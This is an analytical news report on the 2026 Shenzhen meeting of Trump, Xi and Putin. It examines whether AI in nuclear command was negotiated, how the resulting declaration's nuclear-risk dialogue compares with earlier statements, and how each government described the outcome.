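It would also address the danger that a state mistakes spying on its command network for preparation for an attack. An intruder who can read messages in the network may also be able to block or forge them, so a state that discovers an intrusion cannot easily tell its purpose. During a crisis, the state's leader might act early for fear of losing the ability to send orders. AI makes the problem worse by helping attackers find software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

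A ban limited to cyberattacks that use AI would be an odd rule. The same intrusion by human hackers would remain permitted, and the victim would struggle to identify the attacker, let alone prove what tools the attacker had used. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would be simpler to state and at least as useful. The main obstacle would be espionage, because such a ban might require intelligence agencies to give up access they would want to keep.

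### Which subjects the negotiators had set aside

Kommersant reported that the negotiators had removed the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of North Korea from the list of topics. Lavrentyeva, summarising the same article for Vesti an hour later, named denuclearisation as one of the proposed topics. Kommersant and Lavrentyeva were most likely using the word for different things.

Lenta.ru and Kim agree with Kommersant that the subject set aside was Korean denuclearisation. Lavrentyeva does not say whose denuclearisation she means, and next discusses Washington's wish for tighter control over the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. Trump had used "denuclearisation" for cuts by the great powers since early 2025, and others had come to use it the same way. On 16 November the Singaporean broadcaster CNA ran the headline *UN ready to support any denuclearisation effort from US, China,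 Russia talks* (2026). If the subject set aside was Korean, the list no longer included North Korea's weapons but still included the three powers' own, which remained in dispute.

The summaries also differ on how final the exclusions were. Kommersant wrote that the negotiators had excluded the two subjects. Lenta.ru wrote that they had been "practically" excluded, and Kim wrote that other matters had in effect pushed them aside. Since two of the three accounts include a qualification, the original article probably had one that Kommersant's shorter version left out.

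Leaving out Ukraine made some sense at the time. Russia, the United States and Ukraine were holding talks in Abu Dhabi that same day, so the war already had a forum that included Ukraine. Kim described the remaining subjects as matters of global governance on which the United States, China and Russia could agree fairly easily. AI in nuclear command reached the top of the list partly because the negotiators had set harder subjects aside.

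### How far to trust the report

The story spread quickly, and by 12:15 p.m. Moscow time on 11 November at least eight outlets in Russia, Azerbaijan and South Korea had published summaries. All eight credited the *South China Morning Post*, and none added its own source on the AI item. The claim rested on one newspaper and an unknown number of anonymous sources, though the repeated coverage may have made it look better established.

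Sputnik's version could also mislead because it placed Peskov's remark about exchanging views on the agenda directly after the claims about AI, which makes the remark look like confirmation. Peskov had made it earlier in the week, before the article appeared, and was talking about the agenda in general.

The newspaper had published a similar story three years before. Ahead of Biden's meeting with Xi in California in November 2023, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, reported, citing anonymous sources, that a "landmark agreement" was coming to keep AI out of weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. The two presidents announced no such ban. Biden named AI as the third of three points of agreement, with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). There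 was no nuclear pledge yet, though experts thought a later agreement might contain one.

Biden and Xi affirmed human control of the nuclear decision a year later, in Lima. The 2023 sources had therefore identified a subject that mattered to both governments, but they were a year early on the nuclear pledge and wrong about the ban on autonomous weapons. People close to a negotiation often know what officials are discussing but overestimate what leaders will sign. One earlier case proves little, but it is a good reason to trust the 2026 report more on the content of the consultations than on their likely result. The newspaper was also more careful the second time. It wrote that talks "could" lead to an agreement, whereas in 2023 it wrote that the leaders were "set to" make a pledge.

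The sources in the 2026 report said that the working groups were considering a joint statement against nuclear war, and the leaders issued one eight days later. This is fairly weak evidence that the sources knew what was happening in the consultations, because the statement was easy to guess. The leaders of the five NPT nuclear powers had jointly declared in January 2022 that a nuclear war must never be fought.

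The summaries give American and Chinese aims, and even Beijing's private reasoning, but no separate Russian aim. Lavrentyeva wrote for a Russian state broadcaster and would have had good reason to include one. The sources were perhaps closer to the Chinese side, or at least better informed about Beijing and Washington than about Moscow. Russia was the least likely of the three to agree, having reportedly been the only country to oppose wording on the subject at the spring review conference, so an official who knew only the American and Chinese positions could sincerely have believed that consensus was achievable.

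### The last week

Rubio raised the three-way meeting in a phone call with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, The Star reported on 13 November in *Rubio raises US-China-Russia trilateral in phone call with Wang* (2026). They also discussed relations between their countries and final preparations for Trump and Xi's bilateral talks. Rubio's raising the subject fits the pattern since October, when Washington began pressing for a nuclear discussion and Beijing held back. China did confirm before the summit that Xi would meet Trump and Putin on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

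On 16 November, Ushakov told reporters that officials were working on both the agenda and the text of a joint statement, and that the text was emerging from "hard diplomatic work" and "hard consultations". Asked in effect whether they would succeed, he said only that he hoped so. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported his remarks in *Ushakov Says Agenda for Meeting of Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping Is in Preparation* (2026).

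Ushakov confirmed the newspaper's report that the governments were negotiating a joint text, but he did not mention AI or any other subject of the text. He described the work as hard, which is some evidence against the idea that the negotiators had kept to easy subjects. However, three governments that must approve every sentence can argue at length over wording even when the subject is easy.

On the same day, Dmitry Stefanovich, an arms-control researcher at the Center for International Security of IMEMO, a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told Lenta.ru that it would be inexpedient for the three leaders to discuss AI in critical weapons systems (*The Expediency of AI as a Topic for the Meeting of Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping*, 2026). Stefanovich does not speak for the Russian government, and he was responding to the newspaper's account, so his comment is not evidence that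 the item was actually on the agenda.

The next day, Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired that year's meetings of senior APEC officials, said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI-related issues (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). Chen was referring to the safe and responsible use of AI across APEC, which has no role in nuclear weapons.

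No official of the three governments is known to have confirmed on the record, before the leaders met, that AI in nuclear command was on the agenda. The public statements support other parts of the newspaper's account much better:

| Subject | What the anonymous sources said | What officials said publicly before the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | The main area of possible consensus | No known confirmation |
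| Ban on AI cyberattacks against nuclear command | A possible topic | No known confirmation |
| Joint statement | Working groups were considering one against nuclear war | Ushakov confirmed work on a joint text but not its subject |
| The three powers' own arsenals | Washington wanted tighter control, Beijing more transparency | Rubio said Trump wanted to discuss nuclear weapons; Peskov said China was not inclined to discuss disarmament |

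The item may have been real despite the official silence. Governments rarely announce a clause while they are still negotiating it, because any government that then had to give it up would look like the loser. But without official confirmation, the later absence of AI from the declaration is limited evidence of what happened in the talks. Negotiators may have drafted a sentence and deleted it, or they may only have exchanged views.

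The public description of the agenda had changed by the afternoon of 19 November. As the talks began, the headline of CNA's *Xi, Trump and Putin hold unprecedented trilateral talks* (2026) listed the subjects as nuclear arms control and the war in Ukraine, which the newspaper's sources had described eight days earlier as practically excluded.

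## The meeting of 19 November and the text it produced

Trump, Xi and Putin met at the Kylin Villa in Shenzhen in the late afternoon of 19 November, the second and last day of the APEC summit. It was the first three-way summit between leaders of their countries. Earlier visitors to the villa include the former North Korean leader Kim Jong-il and envoys of the Dalai Lama, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt.

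The talks lasted about 90 minutes according to Croucher, while Japan Today's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, an Associated Press story, reported roughly 70 minutes behind closed doors. The figures can both be right, because the part in front of cameras took ten minutes, according to the Russian site Life.ru's *Three Leaders and Ten Minutes in Front of the Cameras* (2026), and the leaders needed a few more to arrive and pose for photographs.

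Trump had already met Xi and Putin separately that day. In the meeting with Xi, their third substantial one of 2026, Trump asked China to buy more from American farmers and spoke of a shared interest in shipping oil through the Strait of Hormuz, which attacks in the Iran war had repeatedly closed. Xi warned Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Trump said that he and Xi had also agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but Putin was not part of that conversation.

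Trump added the meeting with Putin to his schedule. They had last held talks in Alaska in August 2025, where they failed to agree on an end to the war in Ukraine. As the meeting began, Trump said it could lead, or at least open the way, to "wonderful things", according to The Straits Times.

### The opening remarks on nuclear weapons

At the start of the three-way meeting, Trump said that the three countries were uniquely placed to discuss cutting the number of nuclear weapons and lowering the risk of their use. He conceded that giving them up was "not an easy thing to do". Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, an article for the American news site Axios, that Trump's stated goal for the meeting was denuclearisation.

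Xi kept closer to established diplomatic language. He said a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he called on states to make every effort to prevent one, to adhere to the NPT and to maintain strategic stability. Croucher reported that Xi also called for nuclear weapons to be banned and eliminated. China has taken that position for decades, even while enlarging its own arsenal.

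In the parts of his remarks that news agencies reported, Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. He described the three countries as victors of the Second World War with a joint responsibility for peace, and said they shared an interest in settling regional conflicts, including the one in Ukraine. He proposed discussing global and regional ties and energy security, according to Sputnik's *Russia-China-US Trilateral Meeting* (2026).

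The declaration follows Xi's opening remarks more closely than Trump's. It includes Xi's sentence on nuclear war and also mentions strategic stability and the prevention of proliferation. Of Trump's two aims, reducing the risk of nuclear use and shrinking arsenals, it includes only the first. It also omits Xi's call to eliminate nuclear weapons.

### What is known of the closed session

Journalists left after the opening remarks, so everything known about the next 70 minutes comes from the participants and their aides. Trump and Putin both raised Ukraine, according to Croucher. Steve Witkoff, one of Trump's envoys, said Trump told European leaders at a meeting in Berlin that he had discussed a peaceful end to the war with Xi and Putin. Trump left the villa without speaking to reporters.

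One participant, Putin, said on the day of the meeting that the three leaders had discussed threats from artificial intelligence, according to *Putin Tells What Was Discussed at the Trilateral Meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Russia ready to work with China, U.S. to contribute to world peace* (2026) that Putin told Xi and Trump during the meeting that Russia was ready to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance.

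Neither report mentions nuclear command. "Threats from AI" could include a false missile warning, but it could also mean cyberattacks, fraud or software that escapes human control. The Xinhua account suggests that the phrase does not refer to nuclear weapons, because it lists AI governance with free trade, energy security and food security rather than with Putin's remarks on peace and security. A week later Putin said that leaders at the APEC summit had discussed broad international cooperation on using AI, the Russian business news agency Prime reported in *Putin Says Cooperation on AI Was Discussed at the APEC Summit* (2026). His remark is also general, and it concerns the wider summit.

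The best available evidence is that the leaders discussed AI in some form, but no participant or reporter is known to have said that they discussed its use in nuclear command. They can't have gone into much detail. If they divided 70 minutes evenly among Ukraine, AI and the four subjects of the declaration, each got less than 12 minutes, including any time for interpreters.

### The preamble and the first three points

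The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has a preamble and four numbered points, and runs to about 220 words in English. The Chinese government's website posted it at 7:14 p.m. local time, roughly two hours after Sputnik reported the leaders' first remarks. Officials had been negotiating a joint text for days, as Ushakov confirmed on 16 November, and had probably finished nearly all of it before the leaders met. What the leaders said about AI in the closed session was therefore unlikely to change the wording.

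In the preamble, Trump and Putin thank China for hosting, and all three leaders commit to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". Croucher asked what was left to maintain, since New START had expired in February. This is a good objection because the leaders named no replacement for the treaty.

In Point 1, the three countries commit, as permanent members of the Security Council, to reforming the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges and keep to its mission of peace and security. They do not say what is wrong with the UN or propose a change. They also could not amend the UN Charter by themselves. An amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, so Britain or France could block it.

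In point 2 the three countries "plan to increase" the production and supply of refined petroleum products, such as diesel and petrol, and reaffirm the importance of stable energy flows. The background is the Iran war, in which the United States and Iran were both blockading the area around the Strait of Hormuz, which once carried a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, noted in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* that this point contains no numbers, and thought its practical value would depend on whether it led to any easing of sanctions. Russia may also find it hard to produce more fuel while its oil industry is under constant attack.

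Point 3 is the most specific. The leaders recognise that state consent and the immunities of state officials are "of paramount importance", and agree that the International Criminal Court (ICC) and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. The ICC, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. None of the three countries belongs to it, but the court claims power over crimes committed on the territory of states that accept its jurisdiction, whatever the suspect's nationality. It also does not recognise immunity for heads of state. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the unlawful removal of Ukrainian children. Russia rejects the accusation.

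Putin's interest in point 3 is obvious, but Trump wanted it too. His administration had imposed sanctions on the court, and Lotz reported that in his opening remarks Trump said he would propose ways to protect national sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations". Croucher pointed to an inconsistency in the American position. In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, and took him to New York, where he has asked a federal judge to dismiss the charges, claiming immunity as head of state. The US government replies that it stopped recognising him as the legitimate president in 2019.

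### What point 4 promises

The last point deals with nuclear weapons in two sentences and 36 words. The leaders first reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three countries then promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

The promise to hold the dialogue is the firmest in the declaration. The leaders wrote that their countries "will" hold it, whereas they only "plan" to produce more fuel. The subject of the sentence also changes from "the three heads of state" to "the three countries", so officials of any rank could hold the talks.

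Almost everything else about the nuclear-risk dialogue is undecided. Croucher noted that it has no date, venue or agenda, and Glaser noted that the declaration sets no timetable, targets or delegations. The leaders did not say how often the talks should take place or what they should produce. One meeting of junior diplomats in 2028 would satisfy the wording, so a government could delay for years without clearly breaking its commitment.

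The dialogue's two subjects, reducing risks and preventing proliferation, also leave out disarmament, which Trump had pressed for. Governments can make nuclear use less likely without giving up any warheads. Preventing proliferation means stopping other countries, such as Iran, from acquiring nuclear weapons. The three leaders therefore included what the NPT's other members committed to, but not their own commitment to pursue disarmament. They did not name the treaty either, although Xi had done so in his opening remarks.

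Even so, China shifted its position slightly. In Shenzhen, Xi accepted a nuclear dialogue with the United States and Russia alone, a format China had refused in June 2020, when American negotiators invited it to join talks with Russia in Vienna. China has discussed doctrine and risk since 2009, but in meetings of all five NPT nuclear powers, including Britain and France. Xi agreed to discuss only risks and proliferation, which does not require China to accept a limit on its arsenal.

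### The same sentence in earlier declarations

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, then the American and Soviet leaders, agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in Geneva in November 1985. The sentence mattered at the time because military planners on both sides had studied how to fight and win such a war. The two leaders also said they would not seek military superiority, called for faster arms negotiations and endorsed the principle of cutting their nuclear arms by half. They told experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk. Two years later the governments agreed to open such centres in both capitals, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

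Biden and Putin repeated the sentence in Geneva in June 2021, in a joint statement that is probably the closest model for point 4. They too promised talks without setting a date, in their case a bilateral dialogue on strategic stability "in the near future". Officials held the first session six weeks later and a second in September, when they set up two working groups. A vague promise can therefore lead to meetings quickly if both governments want them. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

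The leaders of the five NPT nuclear powers repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022. As Croucher observed, Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at the use of nuclear weapons. The five leaders also promised to strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. They did not mention AI, but unintended use is the main danger of a faulty warning program. The Shenzhen declaration has no such promise, so on this point it is weaker than the text the three governments accepted less than five years earlier.

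| Text | Nuclear war "must never be fought" | Arsenals | Talks promised | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan and Gorbachev, Geneva, 1985 | Yes | Principle of 50% cuts | Faster arms negotiations | No |
| Biden and Putin, Geneva, 2021 | Yes | Groundwork for future arms control | Two-way dialogue "in the near future" | No |
| Five nuclear powers, 2022 | Yes | Existing treaty commitments | Continued diplomacy, no date | No |
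| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | No | No | No date | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, Shenzhen, 2026 | Yes | No | Three-way dialogue, no date | No |

The Lima statement is the only one of these texts that covers AI, and the leaders in Shenzhen neither repeated nor withdrew it. The American and Chinese positions therefore formally remain where they were in 2024, and Russia still has no formal position. The sentence on nuclear war cannot fill this gap because it concerns whether anyone should fight such a war, not who or what may decide to start one, which is the subject of the Lima statement. A government could sincerely believe that nobody can win a nuclear war and still rely on a machine that raises false alarms for part of its warning system.

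### Whether "nuclear risks" could include AI

In diplomacy, "risk reduction" usually means hotlines, advance notice of missile tests and rules for handling incidents, all of which lower the chance of war through error or misunderstanding. A rule on AI in warning assessment would serve the same purpose, so the phrase is broad enough to cover one. The General Assembly also treated the subject as a matter of risk when it titled resolution 80/23 *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*.

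Glaser suggested that the three governments could use the dialogue to discuss crisis communication, doctrine and "the dangers posed by new technologies". This was an analyst's suggestion, not a report of any government's plans, but it shows that a specialist reading the text the day after its release thought it allowed for discussion of AI.

The main weakness of point 4 is that it permits discussion of AI without requiring it. If an American diplomat proposed a session on AI in early warning, the Russian delegation would struggle to argue that this fell outside "reducing nuclear risks", but it could decline to discuss the topic and still keep Russia's promise to hold a dialogue. Russia and the United States both voted against resolution 80/23, so neither is an obvious candidate to insist on such a discussion.

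Officials would also have more pressing subjects than AI to discuss. According to Croucher, Trump told the Pentagon in 2025 to resume testing nuclear weapons, to match China and Russia. The United States last conducted a full-scale underground test in 1992, and a senior State Department official has declined to rule out another. Glaser warned that each government's suspicions about the others' testing could quickly erode confidence. Officials would probably take up testing first, unless they wanted an easy early result. In that case, extending the Lima sentence to Russia would be a natural choice, because the other two governments have already accepted it.

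### Experts' verdicts on the text

Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, accepted that it was "positive" for the leaders to reaffirm that nobody should fight a nuclear war. But "we need much more than rhetoric," he said, calling for action on disarmament diplomacy, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt. He told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best start a process leading eventually to sustained talks on smaller arsenals. Kimball judged the summit by disarmament, which was also Trump's standard, and by that standard it clearly failed. A dialogue limited to risks, if it takes place, could still do some good without any cuts to arsenals.

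Jonathan Eyal, international director of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, thought the most interesting part was the "pushback against international norms and courts", rather than the nuclear language. He summed up the pushback as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." In his view, Putin had gained credibility and escaped pariah status, while Trump had gained a photo opportunity he did not need.

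Eyal was right to pick out point 3, the only one in which the leaders criticised a named institution. But point 3 does not change the law. The ICC's members still have a duty to arrest Putin if he enters their territory, and the court can continue the case without the consent of Washington, Moscow or Beijing. American sanctions put more pressure on the court than point 3 does. Eyal's stronger evidence was the meeting itself, where Putin sat as an equal beside the leaders of two much larger economies.

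Croucher's clause-by-clause reading was the harshest. He wrote that the agreement would fit on an index card and probably belonged in the trash, because nearly every commitment shielded the leaders from accountability, expressed a wish for more fuel or repeated an old promise. He contrasted the unscheduled dialogue of 2026 with the risk-reduction centres that Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed in 1987. That comparison is slightly unfair, since the centres came after two years of work and the 1985 statement promised only a study of them. The Shenzhen text still looks thin beside the 1985 statement, because Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiations under way and a target for cuts.

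Glaser agreed that the declaration was short on specifics but thought it a mistake to dismiss it. She called the nuclear-risk dialogue its most important item and said the test would be whether the talks took place and produced anything concrete. She and Croucher read point 4 similarly and differ mainly over what the three governments are likely to do with it. Croucher sees no reason to expect a follow-up, while Glaser thinks China may accept talks about risk because they would not constrain its arsenal. The experience of 2021 partly supports both views.

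### The APEC leaders' text and Trump's remarks on AI

The 21 APEC leaders issued a much longer text of their own that day, the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026). In its section on innovation, they commend the APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030, which they had adopted in South Korea the year before. They also support "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches", and encourage members to deal with data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of new technologies. They do not mention nuclear weapons in that section or in the sections on trade and connectivity.

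The leaders also adopted a separate statement on technology and jobs, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). Neither text is a substitute for a clause in the trilateral declaration. APEC makes no binding rules and most of its members have no nuclear weapons, so its texts would be expected to omit nuclear command, whatever the United States, China and Russia thought about the subject.

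Trump's speech to the APEC leaders, a few hours before he met Xi and Putin, is more revealing. He called AI "super intelligence", or SI, and said it was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He then said he opposed regulation that would control or stifle it, and that the United States would not allow that to happen. Xi, by contrast, called for wider adoption of AI and closer regional cooperation on digital infrastructure and data governance.

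News agencies disagree about one word in Trump's speech. The Indian agency IANS, using notes from the White House press pool, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation" (*Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Turkey's state agency, Anadolu Ajansı (*Trump Opposes "Globalist Regulation" of AI at the APEC Summit in China*, 2026), and the Associated Press (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026) both had "globalist" instead of "robust".

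"Robust regulation" would include strict American laws, while "globalist regulation" means rules from international bodies or agreements. Trump probably said "globalist", because two agencies reported it and he also used the word that afternoon about the ICC. If he did, he rejected international rules on AI on the same day that he might have agreed to one. But he was speaking to an economic forum about AI in general, and a promise that a person will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons would not restrict any AI company. He could therefore have accepted such a promise that afternoon without contradicting what he had told APEC.

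## How Washington, Beijing and Moscow described the result

The Shenzhen declaration does not mention AI, but that does not settle whether the leaders promised anything about it. Biden and Xi published their Lima sentence on human control only in their governments' readouts, the accounts each side releases after a meeting. Trump, Xi and Putin could have done the same with a promise made in private.

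No promise on AI and nuclear weapons is known to have come out of the three-way meeting. Chinese and Russian accounts of the meeting mention AI only in general terms, and Trump's later remarks about AI concerned his separate talks with Xi.

### Three releases of one declaration

For about half an hour after the meeting, it was unclear whether the leaders had agreed on a text. Vesti reported at 6:20 p.m. Shenzhen time that they had made no joint statement, and that Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, had declined to say how the talks had gone. The first claim was true only in the sense that the three had not addressed the press together. At 6:56 p.m. the Moscow weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported in *Peskov: Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping Adopted a Statement after Their Meeting* (2026) that the text would be out within the hour. Xinhua published *Full text* (2026) two minutes later, and The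 Straits Times reported that the Kremlin had also issued the declaration.

The White House published its version, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), at 8:53 a.m. in Washington, almost three hours after Xinhua published at 5:58. The delay was probably due to the early hour in Washington. In the meantime Trump had left Shenzhen without comment, and Croucher, whose analysis came out twelve minutes before the White House version, could describe the text only "as distributed by China and Russia". The White House version matters because Beijing and Moscow are no longer the only sources reporting that Trump accepted the promise of a nuclear-risk dialogue. American legislators and allies can quote that promise from the White House website.

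The two English versions differ in two small ways, neither of which affects a commitment. Xinhua and the White House each put their own country first in the title and Russia second, as is normal when governments issue a joint document separately. Xinhua called Xi "President", while the White House used "State Chairman", a literal translation of his Chinese title that Beijing does not use in English. News Made Clear's *White House publishes Trump, Xi and Putin peace declaration after Shenzhen summit* (2026) reports that the American version includes the same nuclear-risk talks and fuel supplies, and also has no timetable.

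Translation made a little more difference in Russia. In Xinhua's English, the leaders "committed to maintaining strategic stability". Summarising the White House version, RIA Novosti wrote that they had taken on an obligation to maintain it, which suggests a new duty. The business newspaper Vedomosti wrote in *White House Reports the Results of the Meeting of Putin, Xi and Trump* (2026) that they had reaffirmed their commitment to it, which suggests that little had changed. The English allows both readings, but Vedomosti's fits the text better because the leaders named no step that any of them would take.

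### Beijing's account

China published the fullest account. The state news agency Xinhua posted *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) shortly after midnight on 20 November. It covers the prepared remarks, the exchange of views and Xi's closing words. It mentions AI once, in Putin's offer to work with China and the United States on AI governance, and attributes no remark about AI to Xi or Trump.

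Xinhua listed the Ukraine crisis, nuclear non-proliferation, the Middle East and the Korean Peninsula among the issues the leaders discussed. The *South China Morning Post*'s sources had described nearly the reverse agenda, with AI in nuclear command at the top and Ukraine and North Korea set aside. US officials had also said beforehand that they did not expect to discuss Ukraine, according to a headline carried with EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). Xinhua introduced its list with the word "including", so there may have been other subjects, and the situation on the Korean Peninsula is a broader topic than North Korea's weapons. Even so, the agency chose to name Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula and to leave out AI in nuclear command.

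Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". The quotation directly follows the declaration's two sentences on nuclear war and the nuclear-risk dialogue, so a quick reader could think that all three leaders had endorsed elimination, when only Xi had. "Over time" sets no deadline, so the goal puts no pressure on China to limit its growing arsenal.

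Xinhua covered Trump's remarks more selectively. It reported him as saying that the three nuclear powers bore a special responsibility for peace, and that they should prevent proliferation and avert the catastrophe that nuclear weapons could cause. It omitted his on-camera remarks about reducing the number of nuclear weapons, the part of his position that China liked least.

The agency left out a subject Trump had raised in public, so it could also have left out a private remark about AI in nuclear command. The lack of any reference to AI in its account is therefore weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss the issue. It is better evidence that they reached no agreement on it, because China published the Lima sentence in 2024 and would have had little reason to hide a new version with Putin's name added.

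Xinhua called the contents of the declaration "common understandings". Xi summarized the consensus more vaguely, saying that the three countries held the same view on safeguarding world peace, that major countries should take every nation's legitimate security concerns seriously, and that dialogue was the right way to resolve differences. He called the meeting "positive, constructive and fruitful".

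Xi asked the three countries to reduce misjudgments by keeping up regular high-level exchanges and setting up mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention. The declaration contains no such mechanisms. These mechanisms come closer than anything else in the Chinese account to addressing the false-alarm problem, because a leader warned of an attack could ask the supposed attacker about it. But a crisis line does not limit what AI may do inside the warning system. It helps only after that system has made a mistake, and only if the leader has time to call and believes the answer.

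Xi also used "strategic stability" more broadly than arms-control specialists do. He spoke of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and connected it with peaceful coexistence and balanced development among major countries. Under this broader meaning, trade truces and restraint over Taiwan contribute to strategic stability as much as warhead limits do. This partly answers Croucher's question about what the leaders could still maintain after New START expired. It also means Xi could accept the phrase in the declaration without the arms-control agenda that Washington and Moscow traditionally attach to it.

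Other Chinese statements added little. Wang Yi called the meeting a "peace summit", according to a headline in Vedomosti. The foreign ministry's account of the outcome, as EconoTimes reported it, closely followed the declaration.

### Moscow's account

Putin answered journalists' questions that evening. The nationalist newspaper Zavtra published a transcript of the opening part under the headline *"After the Strikes on the Crimean Bridge We Will Not Make Deals"* (2026). The headline shows how quickly the questions turned to the war in Ukraine.

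A reporter for the television channel NTV asked the first question, about what the leaders had discussed and what would happen next. Putin replied that only God knew what would happen next, but that he would like the talks to continue. He listed UN reform, security in the broadest sense, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, freedom of navigation, and the ICC, and said there had been several other topics. Apart from freedom of navigation, this list is close to the contents of the declaration. It did not include AI or cuts to the three powers' own nuclear arsenals.

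Later in the press conference, Putin said that the development of AI "provides various opportunities and creates various threats" and that the leaders had discussed this too, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The newspaper's headline paragraph mentioned only the threats, which makes the remark sound more focused on danger than it was. RT reported that he also claimed Russia had a global advantage in AI. Both remarks suggest that he was thinking of AI as a technology in which countries compete, rather than specifically of its use in warning systems or launch orders.

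His remarks on AI a week later, about the wider APEC summit, had even less to do with nuclear weapons. According to Prime, he spoke of using the technology "in the social sphere" and said it should serve society, above all in areas that directly affect people's lives.

Putin said that on several important subjects there had been "if not agreement, then mutual understanding". Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported that he conceded the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. According to RT, he also insisted that the meeting had been serious joint work and more than a symbolic event. By joint work he may have meant the conversation itself, since he gave the most praise to the free discussion that followed the prepared statements. He said hardly anyone had expected that discussion and that it had helped the leaders understand each other.

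English-language reports made him sound more enthusiastic. The Straits Times quoted him as calling the meeting "highly productive", but the Russian words in Zavtra's transcript mean "very useful". The literal version fits better with his other answers, because a meeting can be useful without producing anything. The Straits Times also reported that he accused both the UN and the ICC of exceeding their mandates. In the transcript, he accused only the ICC of this, and said everyone agreed that the UN needed to adapt.

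Asked whether the United States could be trusted to carry out agreements, Putin said that the American political system had many counterweights but that Trump was sincere. He added that agreements the parties did not fully implement were better than none. He was talking about relations with Washington in general, but the remark shows how he could regard an unenforceable declaration as worth signing. It also counts against the possibility that Russia was reluctant to join a promise on AI because it sees no point in commitments that nobody can enforce.

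Putin credited Xi with initiating the meeting and setting its tone. This is slightly at odds with the record of the preparations, in which Washington pressed for a nuclear discussion and Beijing held back, but Beijing may have proposed the meeting and Washington its main subject. Putin also said that the talks had created conditions for further agreements, either among the same three countries or in another format, but he did not say what those agreements would cover.

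### Washington's account

The White House said much less. Besides the declaration, it posted a photograph of the three leaders and called their meeting a historic event, according to Life.ru. When Xi visited Washington in September, the administration published a fact sheet listing the results for the American public, titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It is not known to have issued one for Shenzhen. A fact sheet would have been the obvious place to say how the administration understood the nuclear-risk dialogue, including whether it expected the dialogue to cover AI.

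Trump described the summit to NBC News by telephone on the flight home. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported the interview in *Trump: We Agreed at the Shenzhen Summit on Guardrails for AI* (2026). Trump rated the summit 12 out of 10 and said the leaders had built excellent relationships. He said that he and Xi had talked about AI in their meeting, were both very interested in it, and thought guardrails, even minimal ones, were a good thing.

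The newspaper's headline moves this exchange from the two-way meeting to "the Shenzhen summit", which most readers would take to mean the meeting with Putin. The article's closing paragraph adds to the confusion by listing "advanced technologies", without a source, among the subjects the three leaders discussed. Anyone who read only the headline would think that the United States, China and Russia had agreed on limits for AI, though Trump made no such claim in the interview as reported.

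Trump's claim also has little substance, because two leaders can agree that guardrails are good without agreeing on a particular guardrail, who should impose it, or whether it applies to companies or armies. Human control of nuclear weapons would count as a guardrail in the ordinary sense of the word, but the reported remarks don't connect the two. The remarks are consistent with his speech to the APEC leaders earlier that day, because a government can reject international rules and still favour minimal national ones. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* also quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", which further supports that version of the disputed word.

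In the reported parts of the interview, Trump did not return to nuclear weapons, although he had wanted arms control to be a central topic in Shenzhen. Jared Kushner, his son-in-law, briefed the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, on the talks the same day, according to another Vedomosti headline. European governments may therefore know more about the American view of the meeting than the White House has published.

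### Where the accounts differ

The table compares each government's main document or public appearance. Other officials may have added to these accounts in later briefings and interviews.

| | China: Xinhua's readout | Russia: Putin's press conference | United States: the published declaration and Trump's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | One mention, in Putin's offer to cooperate on AI governance | Opportunities and threats, which Putin said the three leaders discussed | Minimal guardrails, which Trump said he discussed with Xi |
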